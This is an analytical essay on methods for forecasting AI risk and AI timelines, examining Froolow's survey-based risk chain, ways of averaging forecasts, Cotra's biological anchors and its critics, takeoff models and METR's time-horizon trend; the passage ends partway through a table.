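*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (Froolow, 2022) puts ranges around the probabilities of the steps in Carlsmith's model. Froolow's background is in health economics, where analysts do this routinely. The essay was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-making organisation that estimated a 15% chance of catastrophe from an out-of-control AGI if somebody invents AGI. The Fund gave 3% as an example of an estimate that would greatly change its plans.

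To match the Fund's question, Froolow assumed that AGI would be invented, dropped Carlsmith's 2070 deadline, and added a step to exclude cases in which people deliberately give an AGI a catastrophic task. Forty-two readers of Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong and the EA Forum, websites where people often discuss AI risk, then estimated the probability of each step. Fourteen of them described themselves as at least marginally expert.

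| Step, given the earlier ones | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI meets inputs that let it do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| This grows until AGI has permanently disempowered nearly everyone | 57.0% | 75.9% |
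| That is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product | 18.7% | 29.6% |

When the survey asked for the overall risk directly, the averages were 23.2% and 39.1%, somewhat higher than the products.

The simulation randomly picked one respondent's answer to each of the six questions, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. Each product is a synthetic forecast that combines answers from up to six people. Slightly more than half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Froolow summarised the set as a risk of about 1.6% and concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

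According to the essay, low and high draws don't cancel out. Four draws of 60% and one of 10% give a product of about 1.3%, and a sixth draw of 100% would leave it there. One low draw is enough to make the whole chain unlikely, because later draws can't raise the product.

### The mean of a product and its median

That explanation holds for the median product but not for the mean. Suppose a chain has two steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the other's. The four equally likely products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their median is 9%, but their mean is 25%, which is what a forecaster would get by giving each step 50% and multiplying.

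This always happens when the steps are independent. Let the first step's probability *X* take the values *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, with chances *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, and let the second step's probability *Y* take the values *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, with chances *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on. Independence means that the pair *xᵢ* and *yⱼ* has a chance of *aᵢbⱼ*. The mean of the product, summing over all the pairs, is therefore:

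Σ *aᵢbⱼxᵢyⱼ* = (Σ *aᵢxᵢ*) × (Σ *bⱼyⱼ*)

The right-hand side is the mean of *X* times the mean of *Y*. The same argument works for any number of steps, so putting a range around a step's probability doesn't change the expected risk unless it changes that step's mean.

In the example, drawing 10% instead of 50% divides the answer by five, while drawing 90% multiplies it by only 1.8. One low draw and one high draw give 9%, well below the mean of 25%, but two high draws give 81%, which brings the average back up. With four such steps, the mean is 6.25%, the median is 0.81%, and 11 of the 16 combinations fall below the mean. In a long chain with wide ranges, most of the simulated worlds will have a below-average risk and a few will have a very high one. So it can be true that we probably live in a low-risk world even though the expected risk hasn't fallen.

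If the two probabilities rise and fall together, the mean rises to 41%, as it did for two steps in the easy and hard worlds. Compared with plain multiplication, ranges don't change the expected risk when the steps are independent, raise it when the probabilities tend to be high or low together, and lower it when they tend to move in opposite directions.

Froolow's own numbers follow the rule. A commenter on the essay predicted that the arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) of the 5,000 products would be close to the product of the arithmetic mean answers to the six questions. The simulated mean was 9.65%. Froolow multiplied the six means and got 9.74%, and thought missing answers explained the small gap. The simulation was therefore not needed to estimate the expected risk.

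The 1.6% can't be an expected risk, because if about 5% of the simulated worlds have a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone add at least 0.05 × 50% = 2.5% to the expected risk.

### Why the galaxy is different

Froolow borrowed the resampling method and the title from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018), which asks why we see no sign of other civilisations when there are so many stars around which they might have arisen. People usually approach this question with the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy by multiplying seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form and the fraction of suitable planets that develop life. They nearly always use a point estimate for each factor.

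Sandberg and colleagues used a toy example to show how multiplying point estimates can mislead. Nine factors multiply to give the chance that intelligent life arises at a given star, and each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.2. The point estimate for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that means 100 expected civilisations, and the chance of an empty galaxy is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But when a simulation draws each factor from its range, the galaxy is empty 21.45% of the time.

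The ranges raise the chance of an empty galaxy but leave the expected number of civilisations at 100, because the nine factors are independent. When the expected number is *N*, the chance of an empty galaxy is approximately *e*⁻ᴺ (*e* is about 2.718). This chance falls steeply and then flattens, from 100% when *N* is 0 to 37% when *N* is 1 and practically nothing when *N* is 100. Suppose *N* is equally likely to be 0 or 200. The average is still 100, but the chance of an empty galaxy is now 50%. The chance is already close to zero when *N* is 100 and can't go below zero, so the possibility that *N* is 200 can't offset the increase from the possibility that *N* is 0.

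The same thing happened when Sandberg and colleagues used their best judgement of the real uncertainties. Their mean number of civilisations was 27 million but their median was 0.32, and they put the chance that we are alone in the galaxy at about 52%.

A catastrophe that can happen at most once has no such curve. The chance that it happens is just its probability *p*, so a forecaster who is unsure of *p* should use the mean. Even in the toy galaxy, the chance of a civilisation at one particular star is one in a billion with or without the ranges. Spread matters for the whole galaxy because the same unknown rate applies to all 100 billion stars.

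An AI forecast would behave like the galaxy if it involved many attempts with a shared, unknown rate of disaster. If the 20 AGI projects all had the same risk, equally likely to be 0% or 10%, the average risk would still be 5% per project, but the chance of at least one disaster would fall from 64% to 44%. This effect can't occur in Froolow's model because it assumes that people only ever invent one AGI, which the essay lists as a limitation.

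### Two ways to average forecasts

The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds. To calculate one, a forecaster converts each of *n* probabilities into odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the *n*th root, and converts the result back into a probability. *Average probabilities, not log odds* (2021), a forum post arguing against this method, gives the example of two experts who assign the same claim probabilities of 1% and 10%. Their odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 9, and the geometric mean is about 1 to 30, or 3.2%. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities is 5.5%.

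Much of the discussion under Froolow's essay was about which of these averages to use, and it makes an enormous difference. The same survey gives at least five answers:

| Method | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| Average each step by geometric mean of odds, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then take the arithmetic mean | 17.3% |
| Mix different people's answers, then take the arithmetic mean | 9.65% |
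| Multiply each person's own answers, then take the geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
| Mix different people's answers, then take the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

Mixing different people's answers across steps lowers the estimate from 17.3% to 9.65%, because it removes the tendency of people who are worried about one step to be worried about the others. Switching to the geometric mean of odds then lowers it to 1.6%. These two choices account for almost all of the drop from 18.7% to 1.6%, which Froolow presents as the result of allowing for uncertainty.

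There are good reasons to use the geometric mean of odds in other settings. It treats 99% and 99.99% as very different claims, which is right because the first allows a hundred times as much chance of failure. It also gives the same result whether one pools the forecasts before or after new evidence comes in, a property statisticians call external Bayesianity. For example, evidence that is four times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false multiplies every expert's odds by four, so it also multiplies their geometric mean by four. *Aggregating forecasts*, a forum discussion, cites Allard and colleagues for the theoretical case and Satopää and colleagues for evidence that the method does well in practice.

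With the arithmetic mean, the result depends on whether averaging comes before or after updating on evidence. After the same evidence, the two experts move from 1% and 10% to 3.9% and 30.8%, which average 17.3%. Updating their earlier average of 5.5% instead gives 18.9%. One critic of the geometric mean thinks this difference is appropriate because the expert who said 10% had considered the evidence more likely than the other expert had, and so now deserves more weight. Giving that expert 56% of the weight, as the usual rules of probability require here, brings the average to 18.9%.

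The case for the arithmetic mean is strongest when someone has to act on the probability. A commenter on Froolow's essay described a button that pays $80 on a win and loses $20 otherwise, where the chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The arithmetic mean is 25%, so pressing the button gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds gives about 9%, which implies an average loss of $11, so anyone who used it would turn down a good bet. The Future Fund had asked for fair betting odds, so the arithmetic mean was the right average to use.

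*My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* recommends the geometric mean of odds by default for combining the considered views of several experts, and the mean of probabilities for combining models with mutually exclusive assumptions. This distinction is roughly correct, because the experts are all judging the same world with different information and errors, whereas only one of the models can be right and nobody knows which.

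By that standard, Froolow's two main claims are inconsistent. The claim that we probably live in a low-risk world requires treating the 5,000 products as possible worlds, in which case the overall risk is their arithmetic mean, about 10%. If the products are instead the opinions of imaginary forecasters, a geometric mean is defensible, but then their spread shows disagreement between people and is little evidence of which worlds are likely. Froolow conceded that either average could be defended, only weakly preferred the geometric mean, and thought both were poor substitutes for the full distribution.

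The 1.6% is also fragile because a geometric mean is very sensitive to answers close to zero. In response to a reader's question, Froolow removed the most extreme tenth of the answers to each question, and the figure rose to about 7%.

### Which step to investigate

Froolow's better argument for ranges is that an average can hide information that matters to a decision. People have 1.97 legs on average, but a clothes shop should still order trousers with two legs. In the comments, Froolow imagined a buyer who hears from an estate agent that a house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then tells her that the risk is 50% if a man called Smith did the wiring and 1% if he didn't. Her expected risk may not have changed, but she now knows she should find out who did the wiring before she spends money on insurance.

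Ranges can show which step in a chain is most worth studying. Suppose two steps each have a probability of 50%, so the combined probability is 25%. Research could show that the first is really 10% or 90%, but could only move the second to 45% or 55%. Research on the first step would then change the combined probability to 5% or 45%, while research on the second would change it to 22.5% or 27.5%. The first step is therefore the better one to study, which the two point estimates of 50% don't show.

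To find such a step in the survey, Froolow compared the answers drawn in low-risk runs (below 3%) with those drawn in high-risk runs (above 35%). For the step about incentives, the two sets were similar. For the difficulty of alignment, low answers were common in the low-risk runs and almost absent from the high-risk ones. Froolow most wanted people to investigate the fifth step, whether humanity could contain an AGI that had started to do damage. This recommendation is more robust than the 1.6% figure, since the fifth step was the only one whose answers still spanned a factor of ten after Froolow removed the extreme ones.

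This is also the step on which the experts differed most from everyone else. Putting the experts' 75.9% into the full group's chain raises the product from 18.7% to 24.9%, which closes a little over half of the gap to the experts' total of 29.6%. Froolow thought this step explained almost all of the gap, which is too strong.

A survey of single numbers can still mislead readers about what there is to discover. One commenter imagined two groups of respondents who all put the risk at 50%. Members of the first group think the outcome depends on something like a coin toss in 2040. Members of the second think alignment is either very easy or very hard, but don't know which. The second group could learn a great deal from research and the first group nothing, yet both would give the same survey answers. Froolow didn't let respondents give a distribution, and some complained that a single number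 couldn't express what they believed.

Even if the risk really does vary widely, people may be able to change how large it turns out to be. If three quarters of experts thought alignment was hopeless and the rest thought it was easy, work on it might look pointless, since it would change little in either case. But another commenter pointed out that the experts might be disagreeing about who will be able to build AGI. Perhaps alignment is easy if only a few rich developers with safety teams can build AGI, and hopeless if anyone can build it without a safety team. Governments could then influence which of these happens, and the wide range would be a reason to try.

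## Spreading probability over the computing power required

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, put a range around the number of arithmetic operations a computer must perform to train transformative AI, rather than around the chance of an event, as Froolow did. Researchers measure this number in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

In her 2020 report, she forecast when a project could first afford to train a single model that would be transformative once many copies were running. She began by estimating how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods.

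### Guesses from brains and evolution

The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, so Cotra used it as a guide to the computation required. But it isn't obvious what counts as "training" a brain. She therefore spread her credence over several hypotheses, which she called biological anchors. Epoch AI gives these medians and weights:

| Training transformative AI takes about as much computation as... | Median FLOP | Weight |
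|---|---|---|
| A human brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Training a brain-sized neural network, with short, medium or long waits for feedback | 10³², 3 × 10³⁴ or 10³⁷ | 65% in all, with 30% on medium |
| Training a network with brain-like processing but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| All nervous systems have performed since the first neurons evolved | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
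| None of these, because all of them are much too low | – | 10% |

Cotra raised the lifetime estimate above what the brain seems to use, because engineers rarely match nature's efficiency. The lower figure would also have implied a substantial chance that the computation used for AlphaStar, an existing game-playing system, was enough for transformative AI. For the evolution estimate, she assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that each did as much computation as a nematode worm.

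The neural network estimates depend on the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to a system has made it better or worse. A system learning to predict the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one learning to run a company might not get it for years. Her short horizons run from one second to about 17 minutes, her medium ones to about 12 days, and her long ones to about 32 years. She considered the horizon length the largest source of uncertainty in the report.

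To combine the hypotheses, let *wᵢ* be the weight on hypothesis *i*, and let *Fᵢ(C)* be the chance that an amount of computation *C* is enough if that hypothesis is right. The overall chance that *C* is enough is:

P(*C* is enough) = Σ *wᵢFᵢ(C)*

Suppose a forecaster gives one hypothesis a weight of 60% and another 30%, and assigns the remaining 10% to neither. If *C* has a 90% chance of being enough under the first hypothesis and a 20% chance under the second, the overall chance is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 60%.

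### From operations to years

Cotra then projected how much computation a project could afford. She assumed the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, until it had fallen a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the hypothesis.

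While all three trends last, they multiply what a project can achieve by about 2.5 each year, or by ten roughly every two and a half years. The evolution estimate is ten trillion times the lifetime estimate, but at that rate a project could reach it only about 33 years later. Exponential growth therefore turns enormous uncertainty about computation into moderate uncertainty about time, though it also makes the estimated dates depend heavily on the growth rate.

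The result was a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. When she released the report for comment in *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra warned that her numbers were "very much in flux" and that she hadn't pinned down many of the inputs.

These are probabilities that the computation will be affordable, not that transformative AI will have arrived. As estimates of arrival, Cotra expected them to be too high for dates only a few years away, because a project might have enough computing power but lack data or regulatory approval. She expected them to be too low for dates like 2075, because people would probably have found another route by then.

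### The 10% left over

The 10% that Cotra kept back limits the forecast to 90% at any date and makes the median later. If she had divided it among the other hypotheses in proportion to their weights, the probability by 2050 would have been 47 / 0.9 = 52%, and the median would have been a little before 2050.

All of the reserve goes to the possibility that training needs much more computation than the anchors suggest, and none goes to an unexpected shortcut. If half of it had gone to shortcuts that a project could afford by 2030, the probability by that date would have risen from 8% to 13%.

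When a forecaster truly leaves some probability unassigned, the result is a range instead of a lower number. If Cotra had said nothing about when AI would arrive in the remaining 10% of cases, her probability by 2050 would have been between 47% and 57%.

The economist David Roodman made a different complaint about the weights in *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*. He thought giving weight to several conflicting frameworks was pragmatic and humble, but that mixing them threw away useful information. A commenter pointed to the usual alternative, which gives more weight to more precise estimates and produces a combined estimate narrower than any of the individual estimates.

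The choice of how to combine estimates matters a good deal. Suppose one method puts the requirement at 10³² and another at 10³⁶, each with a standard deviation of two powers of ten. With equal weights, both ways of combining them centre on 10³⁴. But mixing the two distributions gives an 8% chance that 10³⁰ is enough, while treating them as independent measurements gives 0.2%.

Cotra's hypotheses are more like rival theories than independent measurements, and several of them use the same estimate of the brain's processing power. Mixing them is therefore the safer choice, though the result depends on weights she chose by judgement.

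### A wide range on the wrong quantity

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky argues that the whole exercise is misguided because the computation needed for AGI depends on how much people know about building minds. A forecaster would need to know how fast that knowledge will grow and how much computing power AGI would require at each level of knowledge. Neither is known, and he doesn't think either can be inferred from the brain.

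He illustrates this with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. If someone estimates that the minimum is now 200 and that the smartest people have an IQ of 190, the law implies that those people will be able to destroy the world in 15 years. Even if the law were true, that date would be worthless, because the 200 is made up. Putting a wide range around the 200, or averaging several made-up figures, would not help.

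He also makes a comparison with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He thinks predicting AGI from the brain's computation is just as bad, and looks more reasonable only because we know less about how brains and future AI systems use computation. He thinks Cotra should have concluded that there was so much uncertainty "that we should throw out this whole deal and start over", rather than just listing the ways the report could be wrong.

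Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that the report is better at setting a latest likely date for transformative AI than at predicting the exact date. He argued that once people can afford to build it by one very wasteful method, somebody will probably have built it already, using either that method or a cheaper one. If someone found a new way of building AI, the report's estimate would therefore be too late, but it would still be useful as a latest likely date.

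Yudkowsky had anticipated this. An upper bound of this kind holds only if the wasteful method works, and he suspected that a scaled-up version of GPT-3's design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought something close to that design would probably work, given decades of further innovation. A wider distribution wouldn't settle this disagreement about machine learning.

Karnofsky also said he would accept a forecast based on watts if AI had improved steadily as it used more power, had shown insect-like abilities at about the power an insect's brain uses, and was approaching the human brain's power use, and if no better measure were available. He thought computation met conditions like these but watts did not. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay similarly favored focusing on computation because it had grown by many powers of ten, while the number of researchers had grown by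 only a few.

Another commenter told Karnofsky that evolution and human researchers search for intelligence in such different ways that the amount of computation one needs is weak evidence of how much the other needs. Karnofsky agreed that they are different but still guessed that people would need no more computation than evolution did. Evolution used a very large amount, but even assuming that people would need as much, Cotra's model gave about a 50% chance of transformative AI this century.

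The report is best defended as a way to bound the date of transformative AI, but bounds don't justify a median. Knowing that something will probably happen by 2100 doesn't make 2050 the middle of the range. Cotra treated her result as a rough central estimate because the reasons to expect an earlier or later date seemed to balance, though she admitted that she had combined many of those reasons in her head. A single median date also overstates how much the anchors narrowed the question. Karnofsky's own median was about 2060, but he knew several people who drew on the same report and expected transformative AI within 15 years.

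### Does humility mean a later date?

Yudkowsky has a character called Humbali make one further argument, and makes clear that Open Philanthropy doesn't argue this way. Humbali says that anyone who expects AGI soon has packed a lot of probability into a few years, and that someone who might be wrong should spread it over more years, which makes the median later.

In reply, Yudkowsky imagines an extremely spread-out forecast, with a median 50,000 years away. Although it is vague about when AGI will arrive, it implies about 99% confidence that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years. Humbali has to admit that this would be overconfident.

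Humbali's argument is tempting partly because a wait can't be shorter than zero. Someone who starts with probability spread evenly over the next 20 years can extend it only towards later dates. But there are other ways to become less certain. Suppose a forecaster describes the wait with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. She can keep the median at 10 years and increase sigma, the standard deviation of that logarithm:

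| Sigma | Arrival within 3 years | Wait of over 30 years | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 1% | 11 years |
| 1 | 11% | 14% | 16 years |

For the first column of probabilities, ln(3/10) is about −1.2, which is 2.4 standard deviations below the median when sigma is 0.5 and 1.2 when sigma is 1. Doubling sigma therefore makes a very early arrival more than ten times as likely and a very long wait about ten times as likely.

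The average moves later because the wait can be decades longer than the median but at most ten years shorter. A forecaster who instead kept the average fixed at 11.3 years (the unrounded value for sigma 0.5) would have to lower the median to 6.9 years. Whether more uncertainty makes the date earlier or later therefore depends on what the forecaster keeps fixed.

The possibility that a forecast is wrong is not enough reason to move it later. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn adjusts his forecast for wars, pandemics, economic disruption and unknown unknowns, all of which he says add uncertainty and lengthen timelines. Pandemics are a reasonable basis for a later forecast, since they are far more likely to delay AI research than to speed it up, but the case is less clear for unknown unknowns, which include unexpected breakthroughs.

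Karnofsky moves his estimates later because he thinks extraordinary developments carry a burden of proof, which is a claim about what to believe when a model fails. Suppose a forecaster has 70% confidence in a model that gives AI a 60% chance of arriving by 2035. Her overall probability falls to 48% if her fallback estimate is 20%, and rises to 66% if it is 80%. A commenter on his reply added that, for someone deciding whether to prepare, the burden of proof may instead fall on the view that there is plenty of time, since acting on that view could leave the world unready if AI came early.

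### Successors with a feedback loop

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a takeoff model that started from Cotra's estimate of the computing power required but assumed that AI would help with the research. He divided AI research and development into tasks and estimated how much more computation is required for AI that can automate all of them than for AI that can automate 20%. He measured this gap in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it.

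AI Futures Project explains that research effort in this model grows with the share of tasks already automated and the computing power available for experiments. More effort improves the software, which raises effective compute and lets AI automate more tasks. Epoch AI treats the gap the same way in GATE, a later model.

If the compute needed for full automation is held fixed, a wider gap between partial and full automation brings full automation forward, because AI starts speeding up progress sooner. Suppose full automation requires 12 more powers of ten of effective compute, which grows by half a power of ten a year without AI's help. The wait is 24 years. Now suppose that progress doubles in speed once AI can automate 20% of tasks. If the gap between that point and full automation is four powers of ten, the wait falls to 16 + 4 = 20 years. If the gap is eight, the wait falls to 8 + 8 =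 16 years, but the time between partial and full automation doubles from four years to eight.

According to AI Futures Project, Davidson's original settings put AGI in 2040, though another account gives 2043. Using data on how fast computing power and algorithms have improved moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE gives 2034 with its median settings.

Epoch AI also tried to estimate the computing power required without reference to the brain. Its Direct Approach, explained in Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting*, starts from the measured relationship between a language model's training computation and its ability to imitate text. An AI counts as a match for human scientists, and so as transformative, if a judge would need to read more than a whole paper's length of scientific writing to be 90% sure whether a person or the AI produced it.

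The model still requires two guesses, about how much more text a human judge needs than a perfect judge to detect the AI, and how long the AI has to go undetected. Users enter a range for each, and the model uses these to produce a lognormal distribution of the computation required. It then lowers the probability of amounts that developers have already used without producing transformative AI, and rescales the rest. The original forecast gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, 50% by 2033 and 79% by 2100.

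The dates need the same kind of update. The forecast gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025. Since it didn't, the chance of arrival by 2033 should fall from 50% to (50 − 10) / (100 − 10), or 44%, if nothing else has changed. When Convergence Analysis tried other ranges for the two guesses about the judge, which had replaced guesses about the brain, the median proved fairly sensitive to both.

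### The input that was wrong

By 2022 Cotra had brought her own median forward to 2040. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, looked at what had gone wrong with her original estimate. He used a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who had compared the inputs to Davidson's model with Epoch AI's later data.

Cotra and Davidson were fairly accurate about spending and the price of computation. Their main error was underestimating algorithmic progress. They expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but Epoch AI's figure was 200%, a threefold improvement. Because of this and smaller underestimates, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it grew 10.7-fold.

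An error in the growth rate compounds each year. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP, which is 11.5 powers of ten below Cotra's medium-horizon estimate. Closing that gap would take about 21 years at a steady growth rate of 3.6-fold a year, but 11 years at 10.7-fold.

Cotra said she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on a study of image-recognition systems, in which the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 system, had halved about every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two to three years because researchers can work directly on a clear benchmark like AlexNet's but can't do the same for transformative AI. Later research found that progress looks much slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already made most of the simple improvements, than on hard tasks at the frontier.

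Her cautious adjustment accounts for only roughly a third of the gap between her figure and Epoch AI's, measured on a logarithmic scale. The AlexNet result accounts for the rest, since halving every 16 months is growth of about 68% a year, still far below 200%. Humbali recommends this kind of caution, but here it moved the forecast further from what happened.

The strange anchors caused less error. Alexander reports that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the one based on a human brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the answer. Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model and got a date of 2030. Alexander found this encouraging for forecasting, since correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress would have brought Cotra's result very close to current expectations.

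He thought Yudkowsky's record was mixed. The new kind of AI that Yudkowsky thought would upset the calculations hadn't appeared by early 2026, and computing power had continued to produce fairly predictable improvements. But Yudkowsky had also argued that dates before 2050 were likely because either current methods would work sooner than expected or people would find better ones, and it now looks like current methods are working sooner than expected.

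AI Futures Project also thinks that brain-based forecasts have a surprisingly good record compared with what most people expected at the time. That is generous to the oldest one, which the roboticist Hans Moravec made in 1988. He predicted human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040.

Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so nobody can yet say whether Cotra's range covered the true date. Alexander instead compares her forecast with what forecasters now expect, though they may be wrong too. Her forecast did badly by that standard, because she had given less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median. Her 80% interval began in 2031 and ran past 2100, so arrival in 2030 would fall just outside it.

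Algorithmic progress has been measured at about a threefold improvement each year, which halves the computation required about every seven and a half months, far faster than the two to three years Cotra assumed. Hobbhahn had already argued in 2022 that Cotra's model was overconfident because it treated this rate and the price trend as fixed values instead of distributions. The model let the computation required vary by more than ten powers of ten, but allowed almost no variation in the growth rate used to convert it into a date.

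## Spreading probability over the time each step takes

Lifland and Jurkovic put ranges on growth rates as well as on quantities. In their April 2025 forecast, written with forecasters from the company FutureSearch, most steps are periods of uncertain length, such as the months until AI can handle large codebases. A simulation draws a length for each period and combines them to estimate when the superhuman coder will arrive. The forecast depends heavily on a trend METR measures in the length of tasks AI can complete.

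### METR's time horizon

METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as the task's length. AI systems then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to each system's success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%. A 50% horizon of two hours means that the system completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the system itself may finish them much sooner.

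The 80% horizon is the task length at which the success-rate curve crosses 80%, so it is shorter than the 50% horizon. In METR's first results, from March 2025, it was about a fifth as long.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January revision with more tasks, put the 50% horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it updates its results. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so in late 2026 it cannot reliably say how far the strongest systems' horizons exceed 16 hours.

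Revisions to the measurements also change the trend. The January revision lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. As a result, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Over ten doublings, that difference brings a forecast forward by 11 months. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the results are becoming more sensitive to choices like these as AI systems reach the top of the task suite. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. This correction matters less for a forecast, because a horizon that doubles every four months returns to its earlier level about six weeks after a 20% reduction.

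Daniel Kokotajlo wrote for AI Futures Project in December 2025 that he was nervous about relying so much on this trend, although he thought it was the best single source of evidence. As he understood it, the people who timed the longer tasks tended to be more skilled than those who timed the shorter ones. The way METR fits the curve also means that a system can get better at some tasks but still end up with a shorter horizon. He guessed that neither problem made much difference in practice.

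### Extending the trend to a threshold

Lifland and Jurkovic used two methods. The simpler one estimates how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need and how many doublings it would take to get there.

The definition of a superhuman coder is demanding. It requires that a company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

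The two authors disagreed widely about the horizon this requires. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months of working time, with an 80% interval of 16 hours to two years. Lifland's was 10 years, with an interval of one month to 1,200 years. Lifland thought a horizon of six months on real work would be enough, but that horizons measured on METR's tasks would overstate those on real work, partly because the tasks come with clear feedback and METR timed people who were new to the code. In one comparison, such people took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as METR's own staff. For comparison with Lifland's median, a commenter on the AI Futures Project blog estimated that an engineer spends about 10 years of a 40-year career doing software engineering.

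The forecast started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. With a working year of 2,000 hours, Lifland's threshold of 10 years is 80,000 times as long, or 16.3 doublings. Jurkovic's threshold of 1.5 months is about 1,000 times as long, or 10 doublings. At 4.5 months per doubling, the horizon reaches Lifland's threshold in 73 months and Jurkovic's in 45. Lifland's threshold is about 80 times Jurkovic's, but the horizon reaches it only 28 months later. Even Lifland's interval of one month to 1,200 years spans just under 14 doublings, which take about five years.

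The simulation then adds the time needed to make the AI cheap and fast enough, with a median of 4 months and an interval of 0.5 to 30 months. It subtracts the lead of companies' internal models over their public ones, which has a median of 1.2 months.

The median of Lifland's simulation was August 2027, well before April 2031, when a 73-month wait from March 2025 would end, for two reasons. First, he gave a 45% weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and on that curve the wait is 37 months instead of 73. Second, AI speeds up research as the simulation runs. He estimated that a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast, with an interval of 2.5 to 40, and the speedup rises gradually towards that value.

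The code miscalculated this increase. For a speedup rising from 1.1 to 8.5, it gave 3.06 at the halfway point instead of 1.87. In December 2025 the forecasters added a correction and reported that the mistake had moved the median by about nine months.

### Turning an interval into a distribution

A simulation can't draw random values from two endpoints. It needs a full distribution, and Lifland and Jurkovic used a lognormal for most inputs. If an 80% interval runs from *a* to *b*, the endpoints fix the rest:

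median = √(*ab*)

sigma = ln(*b*/*a*) / 2.563

mean = median × *e*^(sigma²/2)

The 2.563 is the width, in standard deviations, of the middle 80% of a bell curve. For a doubling time of 2.5 to 9 months, the median is √22.5 = 4.7 months, sigma is ln(3.6) / 2.563 = 0.50, and the mean is 4.7 × *e*^0.125 = 5.4 months.

Choosing both ends of the interval also fixes the median. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated from the evidence that the doubling time was about 4.5 months, but their interval implies a median of 4.7. The gap is harmless here, though it could be serious if a forecaster chose the endpoints carelessly.

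When an interval is very wide, the mean is far above the median. Lifland thought AI would need another 0.8 to 45 months to learn to work without outside feedback, such as tests that show whether code works. The median is 6 months and the mean is 21.

He reached the interval by multiplying three rough ranges: 1 to 18 months, a factor of 2 to 10, and a factor of 10% to 50%. He asked o3-mini, an AI model, to combine them, and its answer of 0.8 to 45 months seemed roughly right to him. If each range is an 80% interval of an independent lognormal, the product should be about 0.7 to 27 months, with a median of 4.2. The mistake is small compared with the width of the interval, but it raises the median by about 40%.

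### Adding up the gaps

The second method, "benchmarks and gaps", starts with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with numerical scores. A score of 1.5 is about what the best person could manage in eight hours on each task. Lifland's 80% interval for when AI would reach that score was September 2025 to January 2031, while Jurkovic's ended in November 2026.

An AI that can do this still falls short of a superhuman coder in several ways. The forecasters defined a series of increasingly difficult milestones and estimated the time between them in months of progress at the 2024 rate. Each entry below gives a median and an 80% interval.

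| What AI still has to learn | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that take people about a month | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
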